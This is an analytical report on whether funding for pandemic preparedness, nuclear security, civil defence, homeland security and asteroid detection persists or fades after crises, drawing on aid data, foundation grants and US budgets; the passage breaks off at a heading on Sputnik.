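Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* covers the 2024 campaign. The second-round figure comes from the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness*. Subtracting it from the $885 million that the Pandemic Fund gives for the first two rounds together yields the first-round figure. The third-round figure comes from a 2026 Pandemic Fund brief.

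The three rounds total $1.4 billion, less than a tenth of what the panel wanted donors to add in a single year. In the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), the governing board stated that countries have asked for more than six times the money available. Grants amount to about half of what donors have committed. The fund may be keeping part of the difference for later rounds, and donors may not yet have paid another part, but the amount of each can't be determined from total commitments.

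The fund also says its grants have mobilised another $10.1 billion, with $6.1 billion from international partners and $4.0 billion from the countries themselves. The international part is hard to accept as additional preparedness money because it is almost as much as all the preparedness aid that IHME counted for 1990 to 2021. Some of it will be spent over many years, and some is probably health lending that development banks had already planned and that now appears alongside a Pandemic Fund grant. Counting the whole sum as an effect of COVID-19 would require evidence that the banks would not otherwise have made the loans.

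Some of the fund's grant money also goes to outbreaks already under way. In September 2024 the fund fast-tracked $129 million to ten countries affected by mpox, almost a quarter of that round. A laboratory built for mpox can remain useful afterwards, but a preparedness fund can easily become a source of emergency money, as happened when the United States used Ebola funds to respond to Zika.

Some evidence suggests that the grants fund useful work. Countries measured their handling of 31 outbreaks against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. They met it in 52% of the outbreaks, compared with 14% in the fund's previous report. That report tracked only 5 outbreaks this way, so the improvement may partly be chance. It is also uncertain how much such work protects people. Cross-country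 studies of COVID-19 found that standard measures of preparedness had little relation to how countries fared, while trust in government was more closely related.

It is too early to tell whether the fund has raised total preparedness aid. It made its first grants in 2023, when preparedness aid was far below its peak, and recipients could not have spent much of the money by the end of that year. Donors may also have moved money into the fund from their bilateral programmes, in which case preparedness aid outside the fund would have fallen by about as much as the fund paid out.

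### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Donor governments then cut almost all kinds of aid. Official aid fell by 23.3% in 2025 and was expected to fall nearly 7% more in 2026, according to OECD projections in Zawya's *Spending cuts by G7 test the viability of cooperation* (2026). Bilateral health aid, which governments give directly rather than through international bodies, fell by 29% to 46% over the two years. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) puts bilateral health aid 63% below its 2022 peak, at a level last seen in 2008, and projects that the decline will continue until at least 2028.

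IHME's estimates are much less severe. *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), by IHME researchers in Think Global Health, puts the fall in all health aid at 12% in 2025 and 5% in 2026, or about 16% together. These figures include aid from private foundations and development banks, several of which gave more in 2026. The Gates Foundation's contribution rose by 4% and the regional development banks' by 32%. Some international organisations used their reserves to delay cuts, so their spending may fall further when the reserves run out.

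IHME first estimated, in *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025), that health aid would fall by 21% in 2025, from $49.6 billion to $39.1 billion. That estimate relied heavily on cuts that donors had announced but not yet carried out. It projected that American health aid would fall by 67%, to between $4 billion and $5 billion, and that the Gates Foundation would overtake the United States as the largest source. The later article puts the American cut in 2026 at $668 million, or 8%, which implies that the United States gave more than $8 billion in 2025. Forecasts of preparedness aid based on the first figures would therefore have greatly overstated the drop.

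To separate the general cuts from a loss of interest in pandemics, it helps to write

preparedness aid = preparedness share × ordinary health aid

where ordinary health aid is everything except money for COVID-19. In 2022 prices, ordinary health aid was roughly $46 billion in 2020 and $52 billion in 2023, while the share for preparedness fell from about 2.2% to 1.1%. The total available grew by 13%, but preparedness received half as large a share of it. General cuts therefore explain none of the fall up to 2023.

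We have no preparedness figure for 2026, so we can only estimate it. If total health aid was $49.6 billion in 2024, the later falls of 12% and 5% leave about $41 billion. If almost none of this was still for COVID-19 and preparedness kept its 1.1% share, preparedness would have received about $450 million in 2026, compared with $560 million in 2023. On this estimate, about four-fifths of the fall since 2020 came from the smaller share and the rest from cuts to total health aid.

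Some of the 2020 money probably paid for things that donors needed to buy only once, so the smaller share doesn't necessarily mean that donors forgot about pandemics. The share may also have changed after 2023, but the evidence is mixed on whether it rose or fell. United Nations agencies, which distribute most preparedness aid, spent 18% less in 2026 than in 2025. But the development banks' extra money appears to have gone to strengthening health systems, the category in which IHME puts preparedness.

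Donors also cut health aid at least as much as other aid. Official aid fell by about 29% over two years. If bilateral health aid fell by the same percentage, the general cuts account for all of the fall, but if it fell by 46%, they account for a little over half, and the rest came from donors giving health a lower priority. Britain and Germany said they wanted more money for defence after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and some donors cited the cost of resettling migrants. The cuts therefore seem to reflect competition from another crisis more than fading memory of the pandemic, although a government that still feared a pandemic might have protected its health aid.

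COVID-19 also left less money for preparedness. Many low-income countries borrowed to get through the pandemic, and their interest payments more than doubled between 2019 and 2023. Over roughly the same years, their health budgets shrank by 8.6% on average. This is the lasting resource squeeze in the model by Galanis and colleagues, in which the financial strain from a disaster lasts longer than the fear. These governments have since raised their own health spending by about 8% per person a year, but total health spending in low-income countries fell by 3% a year between 2024 and 2026 because donors cut more than governments added.

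Donors still committed money to emergencies. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026, the United States committed $500 million to the response, and the European Union pledged €493 million in emergency support for the region. The US commitment alone was about as large as the Pandemic Fund's entire third funding round, which went to 20 projects. In the same year, the OECD expected health aid to the Congo and Uganda, the two countries with Ebola, to be about half its earlier level.

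### How much of the surge remained

The retained shares below use 2019 as a flat baseline for aid and zero for the Pandemic Fund, which did not exist before COVID-19.

| Series | Peak | Later value | Retained share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness aid | over $1bn (2020) | about $0.56bn (2023) | 27–46% after three years | Low, because the 2019 level is an assumption |
| COVID-19 response aid | $39.5bn (2021) | $12.4bn (2023) | 31% after two years | Fairly high |
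| All health aid | $84.0bn (2021) | $64.6bn (2023) | 46% after two years, none by 2025 | High for the direction, moderate for the amounts |
| Pandemic Fund pledges | about $2bn (first campaign) | $982m (2024) | About half | Low, because pledges are not payments and more may have followed |

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has secured $1.1 billion in its current funding campaign, 71% of what donors pledged in 2022. The campaign is still open, so the final share is not yet known and could be higher.

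The figure for preparedness aid is close to the one-third that remained two years after the Ebola peak in the study of 2013 to 2017, though that study mixed preparedness with emergency response. In both cases donors kept part of the increase for a few years. It is much less clear whether they kept it permanently, even with a third reading from 2021. If preparedness aid was $0.80 billion that year, the half-life formula gives a half-life of about two years and a final level of about $340 million, which is probably close to where aid started. If it was $0.75 billion, the half-life is one year and aid settles at about $500 million, a clear ratchet. If it was $0.85 billion, the fall is too steady for the formula to give a final level. IHME's estimates can easily change by $50 million between editions, so the series can't yet distinguish a ratchet from panic and neglect.

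## How foundations and private donors respond

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, private donors to nuclear security mostly neither responded faster than governments nor kept funding the work after public interest faded. They could in principle have done both, because a foundation can approve a grant without waiting for a legislature. Russian leaders threatened to use nuclear weapons, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (2022) cites a poll in which 75% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that Russia would target the United States with them. But one of the field's two largest private funders was already leaving when the war began, and it did not reverse its decision.

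### Yearly totals for nuclear security

According to GiveWell's *Nuclear Security*, private money for nuclear security mostly funds policy research, university training, some advocacy and "track II" diplomacy (unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival countries). The sums are tiny compared with government nuclear budgets.

The main record of these grants is the Peace and Security Funding Map. Candid, a nonprofit that collects grant data, produces it with the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. The later figures in the table are totals from the map, as reported in Manifold's forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The earlier figure for 2017 comes from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019), and the one for 2018 comes from an article by Carnegie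 Corporation of New York, the field's other large funder.

| Year | Earlier edition | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | | $45.9m |
| 2017 | $48.1m | $72.9m |
| 2018 | $37m | $83.7m |
| 2019 | | $49.8m |
| 2020 | | $33.5m |
| 2021 | | $27.2m |

The later figures fall by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, but much of that fall may be due to late reporting. The question describes 2025 as three years away, so it dates from 2022, when the 2021 data were new. Candid's total for 2017 grew by 52% between editions, and its total for 2018 more than doubled. If the 2021 total grew by similar proportions, it would reach between $41 million and $62 million, and the fall since 2018 would be between a quarter and a half. Late reports may not explain all of the revisions, because Candid could also have changed which grants it counted as nuclear.

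The earlier editions show nuclear grants falling by 23% from 2017 to 2018, but the revised figures show them rising by 15%. In 2017 North Korea was testing long-range missiles and the American president was threatening it with war, so these are natural years to look for an effect of a nuclear crisis on giving. The data are too unstable to tell whether giving changed in response.

Estimates of how much of the money came from the MacArthur Foundation, the funder that left, vary almost as much. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) put private nuclear funding at about $47 million a year and MacArthur's share at about $15 million, or 32%. MacArthur's own estimate was reportedly about 45%. The Chronicle article, which Toma co-wrote, gives nearly 60% for 2021. That share is probably high mainly because the total was small, since 60% of $27.2 million is about $16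 million, close to what MacArthur usually gave. A funder that reports its grants promptly will seem to provide a larger share of the total until other funders report theirs.

### MacArthur's exit

The MacArthur Foundation set up a programme on international peace and security in 1984. In 2015 it made nuclear work one of four "Big Bets", large programmes with a time limit. The aim of the nuclear programme was to end the production and stockpiling of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in weapons. From 2015 to 2020 the foundation gave the nuclear field just over $100 million.

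At the end of 2020, after reviewing its strategy, the MacArthur Foundation decided to end its nuclear programme. In February 2021 it emailed its grantees and published an assessment by the consultancy ORS Impact, which found that there was "not a clear line of sight" from the programme to its goals within the time allowed. The foundation also promised about $30 million in final grants, which it called a capstone, to reduce the effect on grantees. Russia invaded Ukraine a year later. MacArthur made its last grant decisions in June 2022 and planned its last payments for the end of 2023, according to Kalionzes and Schlater, who worked on the programme. The programme closed in 2024.

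The decision came more than a year before the war, so the war can't have caused it. The foundation was still choosing grantees in June 2022, four months after the invasion, and could have extended the programme then, but it kept to its plan. Kalionzes and Schlater confirmed the closing dates in an article that also described the war, North Korea's missile tests and the failing nuclear agreement with Iran.

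The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers what the final grants achieved. The evaluators conducted 62 interviews with grantees, other funders and experts over 20 months and rated progress in four areas.

| Purpose of the final grants | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the field's main organisations going | $12.8m | 10 | Good |
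| Bring in new people and organisations | $5.5m | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3m | 5 | Some |
| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1m | 5 | Some |

Even the "good" result was modest. Nearly half of the ten main organisations had found some replacement money, but the evaluation counts any amount as a success, and most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. The second purpose also conflicted with the exit, because newcomers trained with a final grant then need another funder to pay their salaries. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave it, partly because funding was so limited.

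Many in the field saw MacArthur's exit as a loss of nerve. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, said it can be unrealistic to expect dramatic change in five to ten years on a problem governments have worked on since the 1960s. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, pointed to the fall in the world's nuclear weapons from over 70,000 to under 15,000 since the Reagan years. If progress comes in rare bursts, a funder that leaves during a bad decade will miss the next good one and leave fewer experts in place to take advantage of it.

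The other reading is that the grants were achieving too little. Relations between the nuclear powers were worsening, the United States had left the Iran agreement in 2018, and the goal for weapons material was out of reach. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argued that a foundation that never ends programmes can't respond to changing times or support new grantees. Some outside observers thought the field had grown stale and that losing a big funder might force it to find better ideas.

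The ORS assessment supports ending the bet on weapons material. It gives much weaker support for leaving the nuclear field, because it did not assess nuclear grants in general, and MacArthur could have chosen a more achievable nuclear goal. The foundation's leadership had also changed by the time the programme came up for review. Palfrey became president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for most of a decade, left in 2020 to run another funder, the Ploughshares Fund. All four Big Bets had a time limit, though according to the evaluation the nuclear one ended earlier than planned. On this evidence, the foundation's planning cycle and change of leaders explain the exit better than fear or a judgement about the whole field.

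### The donors who came in afterwards

Toma expected the loss to be fairly small. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had announced a nuclear programme of about $10 million a year, so she estimated that the field would be short by about $5 million a year once MacArthur's money ran out.

That money was supposed to come from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. According to *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Longview had around $500,000 left for nuclear work in 2023. That left a gap of about $14.5 million, nearly three times what Toma had forecast. She had asked whether Longview's budget would grow, but her forecast depended on the FTX founders' fortune, which collapsed within five months.

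Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, did not fill the gap. According to the same post, it had raised its standard for new grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl 2023), a guide for donors, called the outlook for nuclear funding even worse than in early 2022, although the war in Ukraine was by then in its second year.

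A partial recovery began in 2025. That year, Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview, the donor network Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor promised up to $10.2 million for a joint fund (Carnegie, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). The main awards since then are $3.2 million from Carnegie (Carnegie, *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025), the consortium's first round of grants (Carnegie, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026) and $8.2 million from Carnegie (Carnegie, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026).

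| Date | Source of the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Consortium, initial promise | Up to $10.2m, including up to $4m from Carnegie |
| October 2025 | Carnegie | $3.2m to 7 organisations |
| January 2026 | Consortium, first round | $5.4m to 12 projects, including $3.0m from Carnegie |
| January 2026 | Carnegie, outside the consortium | $5.2m to 12 organisations |

Some of these figures overlap. Carnegie's announcement of $8.2 million includes its $3.0 million share of the consortium's first round, so the two announcements of January 2026 come to about $10.7 million rather than $13.6 million. The first row is a pledge that the consortium's grants draw on, so adding it to them would also count money twice.

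Carnegie has funded nuclear work since 1983, so its grants are not all new money. The consortium's other members promised up to $6.2 million. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) describes the consortium as initially planned for two years, so these members' pledges come to about $3.1 million a year, a fifth of what MacArthur used to give. Even this may overstate the increase, because some of them were already making nuclear grants.

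The consortium appeared more than three years after the invasion. Carnegie's announcement cited both rising nuclear dangers and falling support for experts, so the consortium may have been a response to the shortage of money as much as to the war. Its members, which now include the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, opened a second funding round in April 2026 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Second Call for Proposals*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, lists the Peter G. Peterson Foundation and Coefficient Giving among its supporters in its *2025 Impact Report* (2026), but doesn't specify how much of their money was for nuclear work.

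A shortage of projects can't explain why the field received so little money. Nearly 500 applicants answered the first call, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the consortium awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals, about 8%. Not every promising proposal is worth funding, and some of these groups may have found money elsewhere.

### The nuclear alarm of the 1980s

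Donors had responded very differently to the nuclear scare of the early 1980s. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, both superpowers were adding missiles, and huge crowds were marching for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The Ploughshares Fund began in 1981, Carnegie's nuclear programme in 1983 and MacArthur's in 1984. All three were still important funders almost forty years later, so at least part of the response outlasted the scare.

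The number of funders fell much further. According to Persbo and Seyle, Mitchel Wallerstein, a former MacArthur vice-president, counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. No comparable count exists for the years before the alarm, so these figures don't show how large the earlier rise was. They also don't show how total funding changed, because a few large programmes could have replaced many small ones.

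The count fell by about 7% a year from 1984 to 1988, and by about 12% a year from 1988 to 1994, when the Cold War was ending. If donors had simply forgotten their fear, the fastest losses should have come first, so this looks more like a response to a real change in the danger. Persbo and Seyle add that some funders thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted that private grants had helped to end the Cold War. Many shifted their grants to work on terrorism and civil wars. Two big funders, the Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation, left the field in the following decade.

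The alarm of the 1980s also came when the two largest foundations were setting their priorities. MacArthur had begun giving only after its founder died in 1978 and was still choosing its subjects. Carnegie had just appointed a new president, David Hamburg, who made avoiding nuclear war a priority. In 2022, by contrast, MacArthur had just finished a review and was leaving the field. The same kind of event can therefore lead to a forty-year programme or to no new funding, depending on where a foundation is in its planning.

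### Biosecurity and the collapse of FTX

Some private funding for preventing catastrophic pandemics predated COVID-19. Open Philanthropy gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019. Anyone who looked only at Open Philanthropy's grants from 2020 onwards might think the pandemic prompted a programme that was already several years old.

The large health foundations gave more after COVID-19. In 2017, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome each promised $100 million to CEPI, the vaccine funder, for its first five years. In 2022, they each promised $150 million for the next five. That is an increase of 50%, or a little under 30% after inflation, which is small given that the disease had killed millions of people. These pledges were only one part of what the two foundations spent on epidemics, and much of the rest paid for the response to COVID-19.

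The most prominent new donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 with pandemic prevention as one of its main interests. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million across all its causes, and for a few months the pool of money for long-term risks looked far larger than it had a year before. After FTX collapsed, some promised grants reportedly never reached the recipients, and the bankruptcy court could demand others back, according to Ruhl.

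A charity that won a three-year, $3 million grant from FTX might have received $1 million by November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt, and later returned half of it. The grant would appear as $3 million in a list of announcements, $1 million in a list of payments, and $500,000 in the charity's final accounts. Private pledges can be less reliable than government ones because a private donor is more likely to go bankrupt before paying. Groups that had never applied to FTX also suffered, since they now competed with its former grantees for the remaining donors' money.

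Biosecurity lost funding because FTX collapsed, not because donors lost interest in pandemics. Open Philanthropy continued to favour biosecurity while declining to take over nuclear grants. This left biosecurity better protected from the collapse, since it had a second large donor whose wealth did not depend on FTX. The size of the net change is uncertain without a yearly total for private biosecurity grants like the one for nuclear work.

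Research funders can also reduce biological risk without giving more money. In 2024 NTI and CEPI set up a compact whose members agree to check research proposals for dangers and to require safety measures for the riskiest ones. NTI followed it in 2025 with a forum that includes the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. If these foundations apply the checks seriously, they will influence far more research than a new biosecurity grant could pay for, but the effect won't show up in figures for mitigation funding. So far there is evidence of commitments and guidance, but none that dangerous experiments have become less common.

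### Gifts after other disasters

Private gifts after floods, storms and earthquakes rise and fall much faster than foundation programmes. The Center for Disaster Philanthropy, which advises donors, uses the rule of thumb that about a third of private gifts arrive within four weeks of a sudden disaster and two-thirds within two months, and that giving almost stops after five or six months. If giving declined at a constant percentage rate, these figures would imply that it halved every five to eight weeks.

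The rise in flood insurance that Gallagher measured lasted about nine years, far longer than the rise in donations, though both may reflect the same fear. Insured households renew their policies each year by paying a bill they expect, while disaster donors have to decide to give again. Donors also give largely because of what they see on the news, which soon stops showing people in need.

Very little of the money that foundations and private donors give for disasters goes to preparing for the next one. In the grant data collected by Candid and the Center for Disaster Philanthropy, response and relief usually make up the largest category and preparedness one of the smallest. US federal disaster spending is just as heavily weighted toward relief, but voters can't explain the pattern among foundations, which don't stand for election. More likely, it arises because charities appeal for help for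 named victims, and donors expect their gifts to be spent on those people. A charity that wants to use part of the money for preparedness needs to say so in the appeal, because it may have no right to redirect the gifts later.

### Events, wealth and planning cycles

An event by itself seems to change small private giving quickly but large foundation programmes hardly at all. The best evidence that large programmes hardly change is the record of nuclear funding, but it rests mainly on one foundation's exit and on totals that Candid has revised heavily. The pandemic did bring new money from Gates and Wellcome, which already had staff and grantees working on epidemics. Donors with an existing programme can expand it within months, while a foundation without one first has to hire somebody who knows the subject and persuade its board.

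Most of a foundation's budget in any given year is already committed. Suppose a foundation gives $300 million a year, has promised 80% of it to current grantees, and after an event spends a tenth of the remainder, or $6 million, on work to reduce the new danger. If its next strategy review creates a programme worth 5% of the budget, that programme will provide $15 million a year, or $75 million over five years. The review might take place two years after the event, when public attention has faded, and still matter more than everything the foundation did in the first few months.

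Donors' wealth limits how much they can give, and it can change faster than their strategy. An endowment spread over many investments changes fairly slowly, and American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. A living donor whose fortune is in one company can give a far larger share in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Funding is most at risk when the event that creates the need for it also lowers the company's value. This could happen in AI safety, where some donors own shares in AI firms.

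A forecast of private giving after an event should therefore start with the individual donors. For each large donor, the useful facts are how much of the budget is uncommitted, when the next review is due, whether anyone senior already cares about the risk, and what the fortune is invested in. In early 2022, a forecaster who checked these facts would have predicted nuclear security funding better than one who relied on public concern about the war. They would have found that one major funder was leaving the field on a fixed timetable and that its expected replacement relied on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They would not have predicted FTX's bankruptcy, but they would have had good reason to plan budgets with and without its money.

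## Government spending after nuclear crises, terrorist attacks and near misses from space

In July 1961, during a dispute with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress to triple the civil defence budget, and Congress soon voted most of the money. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was more dangerous, but the civil defence budget barely changed afterwards. Governments can raise spending quickly, but the size of the danger is a poor guide to whether they will or how long the money will last.

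The constant-dollar figures below are in 2023 dollars, calculated using the US consumer price index and, again, an assumed 8% rise in prices from 2023 to 2026.

### Civil defence after Berlin and Cuba

In the 1950s the federal government spent little on civil defence, the shelters, sirens and supplies meant to protect people in a war. During the Korean War, Truman (1951) asked Congress for $535 million for fiscal 1952, and Congress voted $74.9 million, or 14% of the request. Time's *All Out Against Fallout* put federal civil defence spending over the decade before the Berlin crisis at $619 million, or 34 cents per person per year.

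On 25 July 1961 President Kennedy said on television that the government would look for existing spaces that could serve as fallout shelters and stock them with essentials (HISTORY.com, *President Kennedy talks to Americans about the need for bomb shelters*, 2010). He asked for $207.6 million on top of the $104.2 million already in the budget. He also moved civil defence into the Defense Department and, according to a history in the Clements Papers, set out to provide shelter for the whole population.

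Fiscal years then ran from July to June. The votes from 1962 onward are rounded.

| Fiscal year | Request | Voted or spent | In 2023 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the decade before Berlin | | $62m | $0.7bn |
| 1962 | $312m | about $250m | $2.5bn |
| 1963 | about $695m | about $120m | $1.2bn |
| 1964 | about $347m | about $110m | $1.1bn |
| 1968 | about $110m | about $85m | $0.8bn |

Two years after the peak, less than a quarter of the surge above the earlier average remained, and after six years almost none did. Of the government programmes compared here, this one comes closest to panic and neglect in the strict sense.

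Most of the 1963 request was for a $460 million subsidy to help schools, hospitals and other non-profit bodies build shelters. By July 1962, Berlin was calmer and Congress had done little about the proposal. "When the skies are clear, no one is interested", Kennedy told reporters, according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters*. He then wrote to committee chairmen, accepting that hearings on the subsidy would wait for the next Congress but asking for them early enough to add money to the 1963 budget.

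The Cuban crisis came a few weeks after Congress had settled that budget, so the vote for 1964 is the better test of the crisis's effect. Kennedy asked for half as much as he had the year before, and Congress gave him about the same amount as before the crisis. The House passed a shelter bill in September 1963, but a Senate subcommittee shelved it in March 1964.

Some of this decline may have been reasonable. Surveying and stocking buildings is partly a one-off cost, and relations with Moscow improved in 1963, when the two countries signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the government was still far from its stated aim of shelter for everyone, and officials claimed that the return would be high. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* reports a congressional committee's estimate that civil defence could cut radiation casualties from 25% to 3%.

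Legislators had never agreed on the shelter programme. According to one recollection in a collection of nuclear documents published by ICAAD, a human rights group, Congress attached riders to building budgets that banned spending the money on shelters in federal buildings. The administration was meanwhile urging private owners to build shelters in their own buildings.

The civil defence office survived. In 1968 the secretary of the army asked a U.S. Senate committee to extend the office's power to give aid to states by another four years, and said he wanted no new authority. Counting organisations, as Peters and Hogwood did, would show that the Berlin crisis had a lasting effect even though the extra money had gone.

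### Homeland security after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people. American spending on homeland security and domestic intelligence rose from just over $20 billion that year to more than $72 billion in 2011, according to Wyoming Public Media (2011). In 2023 dollars, spending rose from about $34 billion to $98 billion.

The increase built up over several years. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, John Mueller and Mark Stewart estimate that the federal government spent an extra $360 billion on homeland security from 2001 to 2011. That averages about $36 billion a year, but their estimate for 2009 alone is $50 billion. If attention had driven the budget year by year, the increase should have been largest soon after the attacks.

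Mueller and Stewart, in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, add $15 billion a year for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments, which brings the yearly increase to $75 billion. They call this estimate conservative because, as they explain in Slate, it leaves out private spending and the indirect costs of security rules. Including those costs, their total for the decade exceeds $1 trillion, not counting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

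They argue that this is far more than the risk justifies. Their method is to assume that the security measures in place before 2001 would have continued, and to ask how many attacks the extra money must prevent each year to pay for itself:

attacks to prevent per year = extra yearly cost ÷ loss avoided per attack

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Does the United States Spend Too Much on Homeland Security?*, estimate that the increase in US homeland security spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks like the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing each year, or more than four a day, to justify its cost. That implies an avoided loss of $45 million per attack. For attacks on the scale of September 2001, Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Ten years and $1 trillion later*, put the threshold at more than one a year.

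The calculation already accounts for the common objection that there have been few attacks because the security works. It is based on how many attacks there would have been without the extra spending, and four a day is hard to believe. The calculation is weaker for rare catastrophes. Suppose a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $5 trillion, and the extra spending halved the chance of one. The $75 billion would then pay for itself if the chance would otherwise have been 3% a year. Estimates of that chance vary enormously, but much of the money went to measures such as airport screening, which would do little to stop a nuclear attack.

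If Mueller and Stewart are right, the size of the risk does not explain why the funding lasted. By 2003 Congress had created the Transportation Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security, with well over 100,000 employees between them, and had required airports to screen every checked bag. Officials would be blamed if they relaxed these measures just before another attack, but they do not lose office for keeping more screening than the risk justifies.

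### The search for dangerous asteroids

In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks, some as large as the Earth. Congress asked NASA that year for a plan to catalogue asteroids and comets more than a kilometre across that could cross the Earth's path, and NASA opened a small office for the work in 1998. In 2005 Congress set a harder target in law, requiring NASA to find 90% of such objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

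The law provided no funding. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, found that NASA continued to spend less than $4 million a year on the search, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff. The table's figures up to 2019 come from his article, and the later ones come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Asteroid budget | In 2023 dollars |
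|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7m | $5m |
| 2013 | $20.5m | $27m |
| 2014 | $40.5m | $52m |
| 2016 | $50m | $63m |
| 2019 | $157m | $187m |
| 2024 | $296.7m | $288m |
| 2028 (projected) | $81.0m | about $70m |

On 15 February 2013 an object about 18 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. According to NASA, it injured over 1,600 people, mostly with broken glass, and the agency's planetary defence officer called it a "cosmic wake-up call". NASA's asteroid budget doubled the next year, but Dreier points out that the White House had finished its request for that increase before February 2013.

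The share of the budget increase that came before Chelyabinsk depends on the end date. From 2009 to 2014 the budget grew almost tenfold after inflation, and the White House had proposed all of that growth before the explosion. Of the rise from 2009 to 2024, however, only 8% had occurred by fiscal 2013 and 17% by 2014. Most of the increase came years after the explosion, as the budget stayed at about $40 million in 2015 and reached only $50 million in 2016.

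Chelyabinsk could still have helped the 2014 increase pass Congress, which voted on it after the explosion. Congress doesn't always grant such requests. For 2011, the White House asked for $20.8 million, but the programme received $7.8 million.

Dreier argues that the asteroid search benefited from people who had other goals. The large requests for 2011 and 2014 both came when NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. In 2017, Congress started funding a test of asteroid deflection before NASA had formally proposed it. A Maryland laboratory that was about to run out of planetary missions managed the project, and Dreier suspects that some members of Congress were more interested in giving the laboratory work than in asteroids. The spacecraft hit its target asteroid in 2022 and changed the asteroid's orbit.

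The next large project was a space telescope to find the objects covered by the 2005 law. Physics Today's *Effort in asteroid defense under way despite funding constraints* estimated that the whole programme needed about $250 million a year, mostly for such a telescope. In January 2017, almost four years after Chelyabinsk, NASA turned down an early version in favour of two scientific missions. It later adopted the project as NEO Surveyor, but then tried to slow it down. According to *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, the 2023 budget request included $39.9 million for the telescope, although a year earlier NASA had planned on $174.2 million.

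NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the new schedule delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

NEO Surveyor took 86% of the asteroid budget in 2024. The remaining $41 million, which mainly funded searches with ground-based telescopes, was almost the same as the whole 2014 budget but worth about a quarter less after inflation. By April 2025 NASA had found around 45% of the objects Congress had wanted it to find by 2020, and its planetary defence office still had only one full-time civil servant.

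The budget was projected to fall from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, mostly because construction of the telescope would end. The remaining money would cover the telescope's running costs and the ground searches, and would still be about 13 times what the government spent in 2009. The inspector general was concerned that it would leave nothing for another mission.

In January 2025 astronomers gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a chance of more than 1% of hitting the Earth in 2032, but by the end of February they had all but ruled out an impact. A few months later the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by almost half while slightly increasing funding for planetary defence. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* shows that Congress voted $300 million for the NEO Surveyor space telescope in 2026, more than the $266.3 million requested. For 2027 the House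 committee's bill would provide at least $283.7 million, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The scare may have helped secure this money, but NASA had begun building the telescope two years before the scare, and cancelling it half-built would have wasted money.

### Sputnik, and nuclear budgets since 2022

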